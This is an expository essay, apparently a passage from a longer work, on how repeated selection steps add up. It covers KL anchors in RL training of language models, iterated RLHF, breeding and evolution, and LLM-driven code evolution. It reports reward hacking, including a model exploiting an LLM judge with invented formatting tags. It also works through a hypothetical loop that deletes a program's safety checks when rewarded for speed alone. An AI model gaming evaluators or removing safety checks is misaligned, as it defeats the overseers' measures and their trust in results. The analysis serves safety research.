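Language-model developers still limit each update relative to the previous policy, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) does. Many also penalize divergence from a fixed reference, the original model. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with this penalty on tasks with checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL, a method that NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. Each reset returns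 the measured divergence to zero without changing the model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such resets in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a learned reward model as the proxy and a separate "gold" reward model standing in for the true goal. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

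| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For three of the four models, resets brought a clear gain on the stand-in for the true goal, which counts against the expectation that a moving reference does harm. The tilting formula doesn't explain the gain. A run of 1,500 steps with a reset every 200 has seven or eight rounds, so a penalty of 0.3 with resets has roughly the same ideal optimum as a fixed penalty of 0.04. Ackermann and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0.03 to 0.08 on the smallest Pythia model, and none matched the resets. Lowering the penalty each round while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much.

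They attribute the advantage to long training between resets, which settles the model in flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely change the reward. The proxy was more accurate there, and each reset keeps the next round close to the good region that the last one found. How a model reaches an optimum can evidently matter, as well as which optimum it reaches. The advantage was less consistent on a second task, which tested how well models follow general instructions. At three model sizes, resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons, while the ordinary penalty won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%.

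### What an anchor to the original changes

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failures in language-model training, describes runs that look successful because task reward rises steadily. Meanwhile, divergence from the original model keeps climbing and scores on a separate evaluation fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends keeping the original model as the reference and either strengthening the penalty for diverging from it or stopping earlier. According to the guide, frequently resetting the reference is safe only if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference.

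How much the anchor matters seems to depend on the evaluator. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems. When a program checked the answers by fixed rules, the model reached 72.9% accuracy without an anchor penalty and 72.4% with one. When a small language model judged the answers, accuracy rose from 37.5% before training to 55.5% with the penalty, but fell to 1.9% without it. In repeated runs with a smaller model, the penalty helped much less, and the model learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags.

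Image generators show a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues compare results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training with Flow-GRPO, a method that makes trust-region-style updates. One task rewards arranging objects correctly, and the other rewards legible text. The last three columns show quality measures that the training didn't optimize. ImageReward and PickScore are models that predict which images people prefer.

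| Training | Task score | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: original model | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Objects: no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Objects: penalty to original | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text: original model | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Text: no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text: penalty to original | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

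The anchored models scored nearly as well on the task and lost much less elsewhere. They scored slightly better than the original on both preference measures.

Zhu and colleagues also varied how quickly their own method updates the moving reference toward the model. With fast updates, the text score rose sooner, but divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The images became plain lettering on flat backgrounds, which scores well with a text-recognition program but leaves out the rest of the prompt. DiffusionNFT, another method with a moving reference, reached 0.97 on text in their tests, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81, even at an early checkpoint. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the Flow-GRPO rows are better evidence of the anchor's effect.

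A short calculation shows why an anchor works. Let each step pay a penalty β₁ for divergence from the previous step and β₂ for divergence from the original. If the current policy is p(a) · exp(c·U(a)), rescaled, then the exact optimum of the next step has the same form, with

c(next) = (1 + β₁c) / (β₁ + β₂).

Starting from zero, c rises towards 1/β₂ and never passes it. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.1, it levels off at 10. Without the second penalty, it would reach 100 after 100 steps and keep growing. When both penalties apply, the fixed reference determines how far the policy can get, and the moving reference affects only how fast it gets there.

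### Refreshing the evaluator

Accumulated tilting assumes a fixed score, but developers can replace the evaluator as the policy changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against that model. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and train a new reward model before each later round.

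Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million parameters. With fresh comparisons, the gap between the proxy and the stand-in narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at such distances. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every variant.

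The best results came from keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. The evaluator's training data then grows with each round, without the policy's departure from the original model carrying over to the next.

Continuing from the last policy did worst. The policy diverged further and further from the original, overoptimized again in the second round, and had an average true score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then its outputs had lost much of their variety, so there was little to choose from in later rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new parameters gave steady improvement, but it couldn't fix the runs that had gone badly wrong. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that restarting gives up whatever continued optimization might have gained.

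The tilting formula suggests that new evaluators help when their errors are independent. If the score changes each round, the exponent contains the sum of all K scores. Suppose each score is the true goal plus an independent error of similar size. The goal's part of the sum grows in proportion to K, but the total error typically grows only with √K, so the goal makes up more of the sum as rounds are added. An error that every reward model shares grows as fast as the goal does. Reward models that start from the same network and learn from similar data probably share some of their errors, which may be part of the reason the overoptimization never quite disappeared.

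### What repeated steps rarely reach

In theory, an output's rarity adds little delay when the reference moves after each step. If an output has a probability of 10^−20 and scores 1, and every other output scores 0, 46 exact steps with β = 1 bring its odds to about even. But a training run can't take those steps unless the output appears in a sample, and at 1,000 samples per round, it would take about 10^17 rounds to appear for the first time.

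Finite sampling also limits repeated quantilization. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 outputs and trains a model on the top 1,000. If the model only repeats those examples, three more rounds at q = 0.1 leave a single output and further rounds change nothing, so the whole process is equivalent to best-of-10,000 sampling.

Even exact quantilization has diminishing returns, because each round narrows the spread of scores. With normally distributed scores and q = 0.1, the first round raises the mean by 1.75 of the original standard deviations, the second by 0.91 and the third by 0.70. Six rounds raise it by 4.95 in total. If something restored the spread after each round, as mutation does in evolution, six rounds would raise it by 10.5.

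Trained models fall between these cases because they generalize from their examples. A model that learns from slightly unusual outputs may start to produce more unusual ones, which the next round can select. This can happen only if the intermediate outputs already score better than ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues list the original model's coverage as a basic limitation of their method. If that model rarely shows the desired behaviour, there is little for the reward to reinforce, and continued training on the model's own outputs can narrow their variety further. They suggest adding real examples. In one test, their trained model still failed to draw convincing blue and green zebras, although its training data covered the colours about equally.

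The same obstacle applies to harmful behaviour. A rare harmful output is hard to reach if no intermediate step raises the proxy score, and much easier if every small step does.

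## Cumulative selection in evolution and breeding

A model that learns only from its own best outputs tends to lose the variety that further selection needs. Plants and animals lose it much more slowly, so biology has some of the longest records of mild selection adding up. In each generation, individuals differ, partly because of their genes. Some leave more offspring because they survive better or because a breeder picks them. The offspring inherit their parents' genes in new combinations, with a few new mutations, and the next round of selection starts from them.

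### Keeping partial gains

Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of this cycle in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that looks for the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The phrase has 28 characters, each a letter or a space, so a random string matches it about once in 10^40 tries. The program starts from a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the phrase, and starts again from that copy. In the run Dawkins printed, it reached the phrase in 43 generations.

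Keeping partial successes makes the search much faster. A simpler program replaces one randomly chosen character at a time and undoes the change if the match gets worse. When m characters are wrong, each try corrects one of them with probability (m/28) · (1/27). Adding up the expected waits from 28 wrong characters down to none gives about 3,000 tries. The thief whose dials click one at a time has the same advantage.

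Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one important way, because it scores every string against a distant target, which natural selection does not have. A half-formed organ spreads only if it already helps its owner survive or reproduce. The program assumes that a path of small improvements exists and shows how much effort cumulative selection saves when it does.

### The breeder's equation

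Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives the formula that breeders use to predict one round of selection:

R = h² · S.

S is the selection differential, the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic effects parents pass on directly. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average.

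Keeping the top 10% of a normal distribution raises the average by 1.75 standard deviations, so ten rounds give a total selection differential of about 17.5 standard deviations if the spread recovers after each round. An equally severe single selection would keep the top 10^-10 of the original population, whose average is only about 6.5 standard deviations above the original mean. The population mean shifts by each figure multiplied by heritability. At 25%, Hill's figure for the weight of broilers (chickens raised for meat), the ten rounds shift it by 4.4 standard deviations and the single selection by 1.6.

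The single selection also needs far more animals. Ten rounds of 1,000 birds use 10,000 birds in total, while finding one bird in ten billion takes about a quarter of all the chickens that farmers raise worldwide in a year.

The comparison holds only if the spread recovers. The usual justification is the infinitesimal model, in which a trait depends on so many genes of tiny effect that selection hardly changes how common any one of them is. Two heavy parents are heavy because of partly different genes, so their offspring receive new mixtures, and some are heavier than either parent. The spread still shrinks a little at first because the chosen parents resemble one another. With 25% heritability and the top 10% kept, this lowers the ten-round total from 4.4 to about 3.9 standard deviations.

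The starting variation eventually runs out because small populations lose genetic variants by chance. In the infinitesimal model, the total response from that variation is 2N_e times the response of an early generation, where the effective population size N_e is the size of an idealized population that would lose variants equally fast. N_e is around 100 for some modern cattle breeds, so the total response from their starting variation would be about 200 times that of an early generation. New mutations add more variation, typically raising heritability by about 0.1 percentage points per generation.

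Breeders have an evaluator problem too, because they can't see an animal's genetic merit directly and have to estimate it. In a more general form of the equation, progress per generation is the strength of selection multiplied by the genetic standard deviation and by the accuracy of the breeder's estimates, meaning the correlation between estimated and true merit. Hill reports that genetic markers raised the accuracy of predicted milk yield for young American bulls from 0.32 to between 0.56 and 0.58. With the same strength of selection, that would produce nearly 1.8 times the progress per generation, the same gain as making selection nearly 1.8 times as strong at the old accuracy.

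### How far populations have moved, and might move

In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. The starting population had 4–6% oil and 8–12% protein. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, 100 generations of selection produced a high-oil line with 20% oil, a low-oil line with 1% oil, a high-protein line with 32% protein, and a low-protein line with 4% protein. The high lines were still responding to selection. The low lines had stopped, one with almost no oil left and the other presumably at the minimum protein for a viable seed.

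Hill describes an analysis of a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines after 70 generations. It found about 50 regions of the genome contributing to a difference of 17 percentage points, none by more than about 0.3 points. Their effects essentially added together, as the infinitesimal model assumes. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that when researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the low lines responded rapidly. Their response is unusually direct evidence that selection can move a population far beyond its original range and still leave plenty of variation to select from.

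Researchers have to rely on calculations for natural evolution over longer periods. Nilsson and Pelger (1994) estimated how long a camera-type eye would take to evolve from a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue between a transparent layer and a dark one. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* explains that in their model, a length, width or protein density changes by only 0.005% per generation, and each change that improves the calculated image stays. The whole sequence takes about 364,000 generations. Steps of 0.005% compound to an 80-million-fold change over that many generations.

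The breeder's equation shows how mild the selection could be. If heritability is 50% and a trait's standard deviation is 1% of its average, progress of 0.005% per generation needs a selection differential of 0.01 standard deviations. Removing the worst 1 in 300 individuals each generation is enough. This corresponds to a quantilizer with a q of about 0.997.

The estimate assumes that a slightly better image always gives an advantage, and that an improving step is always available. It comes from a theoretical model in which no virtual animals competed, though people often call it a simulation. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for varying the model's assumptions. Preliminary analyses with the tool support the original result, but they cover only the geometry of an isolated eye. An animal also needs nerves and a brain that can use the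 image. The calculation is good evidence that small steps don't take too long to build an eye's optics, but it provides little evidence about how long a whole visual system takes to evolve.

The figures for selection among human embryos are also projections. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, though large effects were possible over several generations. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a later cost-benefit analysis, estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 9 IQ points, based on how much of the variation in intelligence common genetic variants were thought to explain.

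Iterated embryo selection would repeat the selection of embryos without waiting for each generation to grow up. Laboratories would derive eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells, combine them into new embryos and select again. According to the EA Forum's entry *iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and the main technical obstacle is deriving the eggs and sperm.

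If every round added 9 points, ten rounds would add 90, or six standard deviations. On the same assumptions, choosing the best of ten billion embryos would add only about 38. Ninety is almost certainly too high, because variation would shrink and the genetic predictor would be applied to genomes unlike any in its training data. The prediction for one round is much more reliable than the one for ten, for the same reason that a proxy is most reliable near the reference.

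### Selection as repeated reweighting

Suppose a genotype g, a particular set of genes, makes up a share x(g) of a population. Let w(g) be its relative fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. Without sex or mutation, its expected share in the next generation is x(g) · w(g). This is the exponential reweighting of the previous section, with β = 1 and the logarithm of fitness as the score.

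Sex complicates this, because it breaks up genotypes in every generation. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, showed that under weak selection the standard equations for sexual populations still match a known learning rule, the multiplicative weights update. In their account, each gene is a player in a repeated game, and its variants, called alleles, are the player's options. All the genes share one payoff, the fitness of the organism. If d_i is the share of allele i, the rule is

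d_i(next) = d_i · (1 + η·ℓ_i) / Σ_j d_j · (1 + η·ℓ_j),

where ℓ_i is the allele's average payoff over the genetic combinations it appears in, and η is a small step size. Since 1 + ηℓ is close to exp(ηℓ) when η is small, each gene in effect takes a KL-regularized step with β = 1/η, starting from the previous generation. An allele with a steady 1% advantage over its rival goes from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations.

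Computer scientists, statisticians and economists have discovered the multiplicative weights update algorithm many times, as Barton, Novak and Paixão note in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*. Evolution's equivalence to this algorithm does not show that evolution is an excellent optimizer. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, extended the equivalence to selection of any strength but disputed what Chastain and colleagues had claimed about convergence and fitness. *Game changing mutation* objects that Chastain and colleagues' 2014 paper never shows that the process converges or that fitness keeps rising. In its own model, sexual populations climb to a local maximum, a genotype better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best.

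The same mathematics limits how fast selection can shape a genome. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure the information selection has accumulated as the KL divergence, in bits, between the probabilities of a population's possible states with selection and without it. For example, if selection determines which of the four DNA letters occupies each of n sites, it has put 2n bits into the genome.

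They measure the cost of selection in one generation as

C = Σ x(g) · w(g) · log2 w(g).

This is the KL divergence between drawing a parent with selection and drawing one at random from the same population. The information gained in a generation is at most k·N·C on average, where N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

The proof uses the chain rule from the section on fixed references. The divergence of a population's whole history from unselected evolution is the starting divergence plus the expected divergence each generation adds, and the divergence of its final state can't exceed that total. The reference is a fixed process, evolution without selection, even though the population keeps changing. Each generation's kN draws of parents count as decisions.

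Weak selection comes closest to this limit. Suppose one individual in an asexual population of 100 carries a useful new allele. A breeder can guarantee that the allele takes over by letting only that individual reproduce. This takes log2(100), or 6.6, bits of selection and gains 6.6 bits of information, a ratio of one to one. Very weak selection can gain up to 100 bits of information per bit of selection, because it changes the odds of the final outcome without forcing the allele to spread improbably fast.

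Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites, each with a bad allele and a good allele that raised fitness by 1%. Selection was hard to notice at any one site or in any one generation. In the long run, a good allele was present at each site about 67% of the time instead of 50%, which amounts to 0.088 bits per site and 88 bits over all the sites. The average genome had about 670 good alleles, nearly 11 standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. A random genome would have that many less than once in 10^26 draws. Maintaining this took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

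This result depends on recombination. Without it, good alleles in different individuals compete instead of combining, and the population maintains less information at any given cost. In theory, a recombining population with an effective size of 10,000 could accumulate up to 600 bits per generation at a cost of 0.03, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and some probably reversed earlier gains.

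### What happens to the traits nobody selects

Broilers show how far repeated selection for commercial traits can go. Researchers raised birds of a 1957 strain alongside commercial birds from 2001. At eight weeks, the older strain averaged 0.81 kg and the newer one 3.95 kg. Breast meat made up 11.4% of the older birds and 21.3% of the newer ones. Based on comparisons using old and modern feed, researchers attribute at least 80% of such differences to genes. Even if the standard deviation of the 1957 birds' weight had been as high as 15% of their average, the average 2001 bird would be about 26 standard deviations above that average, so no farmer in 1957 could have found such a bird by searching.

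Fast growth came with weaker legs and poorer survival. In dairy cattle, selection for milk lowered fertility. Hill describes this as typical of intensive selection on a few traits, which he says mostly harms traits connected with survival and reproduction. Many genes affect several traits, and a mutation that adds weight can spread under selection even if it also does some harm.

A small genetic correlation is enough. Suppose weight and leg strength each have a heritability of 25%, with a genetic correlation of −0.2. A breeder who keeps the heaviest 10% lowers leg strength by

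1.75 × 0.25 × 0.2 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations

in one round, a change few people would notice. If nothing else changes, ten rounds lower it by nearly 0.9 standard deviations and fifty by about 4.4.

The Illinois high-protein maize reached about 30% protein, but *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* explains that most of the increase came from zeins, storage proteins that lack the essential nutrient lysine. Lysine makes up a smaller share of the protein than in ordinary maize, so the increase in total protein overstates the improvement in food value.

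Breeders responded by selecting on more traits. A selection index ranks animals by a weighted sum of their trait scores, and breeders can choose the weights to offset unwanted correlations. In the example above, suppose that body weight and leg strength share no environmental influences. Ranking birds by body weight plus one-fifth of leg strength, both in standard deviations, then stops leg strength from falling and reduces the gain in body weight by only about 5%. In practice, Hill reports that survival and leg quality both improved in broilers once breeders selected more strongly for them.

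This answers the simplest worry about proxies, since the harm was gradual, somebody noticed it, and enough variation remained to correct it. But an index protects only the traits that breeders have thought of and can measure. Hill advises breeders to be aware of all the important traits, and a designer with an incomplete proxy can't be sure of doing that. Keeping the 1957 strain let researchers measure how much the birds had changed, but it didn't limit the change.

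### Where evolution differs from a designed optimizer

Chance plays a much larger part in evolution than in a computer program that can save its best result. A single new allele with a 1% advantage dies out about 98% of the time in a large population, usually within a few generations, because its few carriers happen not to pass it on. Chance also makes it hard to tell which genetic changes selection caused. In the Illinois oil lines, differences at six marker genes after 68 cycles could be due largely to drift, according to *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction*.

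Natural selection doesn't favor a harmful change that would allow a larger gain ten generations later, so a population can stay on a local maximum even when a much better design exists. A population may also be unable to evolve in some directions because it has no genetic variation in them. Hill notes that studies of several traits at once often find such directions, though small samples can give the same impression. A human designer can look ahead, start over or borrow a part from an unrelated machine. Breeders can do some of this by planning crosses over several generations and bringing in other stock.

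For safety, the most important difference between natural evolution and breeding is the target. In nature, the traits that count as fit change with climate, predators and competitors, so later selection can undo earlier gains. A breeding company or a training program can apply the same score indefinitely, so all of its steps can add up in one direction. Natural evolution also has no designer whose goals a proxy could fail to capture. The broiler chicken is therefore a better example than the eye of what can go wrong when people choose the score.

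## Language models that propose and automated evaluators that select

Breeders choose the score but must work with whatever variation mating and mutation supply. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a large language model (LLM) supplies the variation and an ordinary program does the scoring. The model rewrites a piece of code, the program runs the new version and measures the result, and good versions go back to the model for further changes. Each proposal is a single sample from the model, with no selection. Any gain beyond the model's own ability has to come from selecting proposals and building on them.

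### One turn of the loop

The pattern comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of n-digit lists, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With n = 8 there are only 6,561 lists, but far too many possible collections to search. FunSearch therefore evolves a short function that gives each list a priority. A fixed program adds lists in order of priority, skips any that would break the rule, and scores the function by the size of the resulting collection.

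FunSearch keeps a database of programs that have run correctly, along with their scores. Each turn, it picks two of them and puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1. The prompt ends with an empty function header for version 2, and the language model fills in the function. The evaluator runs the new function and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output. Otherwise the function and its score go into the database.

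Much of the selection happens when FunSearch chooses programs for the prompt. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and picks group i, with score s_i, with probability

P_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T).

This is the exponential formula for KL-regularized choice, with T in place of β and a reference that gives every group the same probability. T falls steadily as programs accumulate and then returns to its starting value, so selection repeatedly becomes stricter and then loosens again. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

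Selection this strong could soon fill the database with near-copies of one program. Grouping programs that have the same scores helps prevent that, because a hundred such programs compete as one. FunSearch also divides the database into islands that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

The language model supplies the ordinary proposals, and its parameters don't change during the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", whose suggestions improve only marginally on the programs already in the database. The evaluator, the sampling formula and the island resets supply the selection pressure. The prompt probably adds a little more pressure, since it shows the model a worse version followed by a better one, and the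 model can continue that pattern.

### What the loops have found

In eight dimensions FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size, and the paper's results took on the order of a million samples. On a related problem, concerning how fast cap sets grow with n, FunSearch raised a known lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total gain therefore came after people had changed what the loop was searching. (The best upper bound is 2.756, so the question remains wide open.)

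The gains were larger on a practical problem, packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, a standard rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.03% more than that minimum.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that it uses much stronger language models and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. They tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

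Many of the improvements were small. For example, the largest known number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593. But AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 algorithm takes 49, and Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on it in that setting. AlphaEvolve beat the record for 14 matrix sizes, including this one. It got there by rewriting a standard optimization program through a sequence of 15 mutations, which changed the program's optimizer, loss function and starting values.

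Google has put some of the evolved programs into use. One, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up an important routine for training the Gemini language models by an average of 23%, which shortened overall training time by 1%.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on a wider set of 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and failed to match it in others, which the paper also documents. For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for mathematical objects rather than the objects themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. A single call to the language model could therefore start a search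 through millions of candidates, and the final object often came from several specialized programs run one after another. This is a very direct example of a moving reference, because each program starts from the previous one's result.

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. One of their experiments shows that the search can depend heavily on the information people give it. When they asked for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in geometry over finite fields, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre ones. After they added that a set of a certain smaller size was possible, it immediately found much better sets and eventually reached that size.

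Open versions of the loop soon followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matches or surpasses AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. EvoX (2026) evolves its selection rule along with the programs. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for customers who can supply working code and a way to measure it.

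In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test that the company repeats for each new version of its language model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correct results. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

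Speed-ups multiply, so 42 improvements of 10% would be enough for a 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the factor depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent a real-world speed-up in training. Google's gain was 23% on one routine but 1% overall, which suggests how large the difference can be.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

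### How much of this comes from accumulation

An impressive result from a long loop doesn't prove that the loop was necessary. The same model might have found something equally good if its users had simply asked it many times and kept the best answer.

Novikov and colleagues checked this on matrix multiplication and the problem of touching spheres. One variant removed evolution, so the language model received the same starting program every time. Another left out background information about the problem. They report, from three runs of each variant, that every component they removed had contributed significantly to the results. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps on these two hard problems, but it comes from the system's own developers, and later comparisons have been less favourable.

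*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares simple baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. The simplest baseline, which samples programs independently and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. Another baseline samples a batch of programs, then shows the model a random few of those that ran successfully before asking for the next batch. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, even though it doesn't favour higher-scoring programs until it picks the final winner. Each comparison uses only one ShinkaEvolve run because the runs are expensive.

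Changing the problem improved results more than changing the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested reached the same value. When they rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best circle packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them.

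Researchers usually compare methods by the number of programs proposed. But an evolutionary prompt contains the program to improve and part of the database, so it is long and gets longer. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that an evolutionary proposal uses on average about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget.

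They reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all with the same language model, and compared them with 8,000 independent samples per task. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Cloudcast plans data transfers at low cost, and PRISM schedules requests to language models. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score, as a range over the three systems. It excludes transaction schedules that left out part of the work.

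| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal cost, evolution is clearly ahead on only one task in five. These margins are lower limits, because the independent samples ran out while the evolutionary runs were still improving. The last doubling of the number of samples, which used the full set, improved the sampled result by less than 4% on every task. But a few per cent can matter a great deal in mathematics, where a new record often differs from the old one only in the fourth digit.

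Oved and colleagues attribute the Heilbronn result to a long path of improvements, along which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. The figures from Gideoni and colleagues fit this explanation. On their Heilbronn problem, the baseline in which the model is shown earlier programs scored 9% higher than independent sampling. On the touching-spheres problem, the $20 methods reached only 402 to 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, although it probably had a much larger budget and more expert help.

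Accumulating steps seems to help when a good answer is very rare in a single attempt and partial progress raises the score, as with the thief's dials. Users can sometimes design the score to reward partial progress. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have scored each arrangement by the number of touching cylinders. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster, because it rewarded moving cylinders closer together before they touched. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch isn't suited to proving theorems because the task lacks such partial credit.

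### Why mild proposals don't make the loop mild

The natural reference for the loop is the same language model repeatedly editing its own latest program without selection. When selection happens at every step, the likelihood-ratio bounds for the steps multiply, as in any chain of decisions. If each of 15 successive mutations were the best of 100 proposals, a sequence of edits could become up to 100^15, or 10^30, times likelier than under that reference, after 1,500 proposals in total. Picking the best of 1,500 independent samples can make an outcome at most 1,500 times likelier.

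Suppose a program contains ten safety checks, each of which slows it down slightly, and a loop selects the fastest of 100 proposed edits in each round, rewarding speed alone. One proposal in a hundred deletes one of the remaining checks, and no other edit saves as much time. The selected edit then deletes a check in 63% of rounds, and all ten are gone after about 16 rounds on average. Without selection, ten edits in a row would delete all ten checks once in 10^20 runs. The model makes each of these edits fairly often, and a reviewer who saw only one might think it reasonable.

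When samples are drawn independently, the expected harm of the best of 8,000 is at most 8,000 times that of a single sample. This bound is weak, but an evolved program has no comparable bound relative to the model's answer to the original request, because the loop's later prompts contain earlier winners. On tasks like the four in the table where evolution gained 5% or less, a developer would give up little performance by sampling independently to keep this bound.

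### When the loop exploits its evaluator

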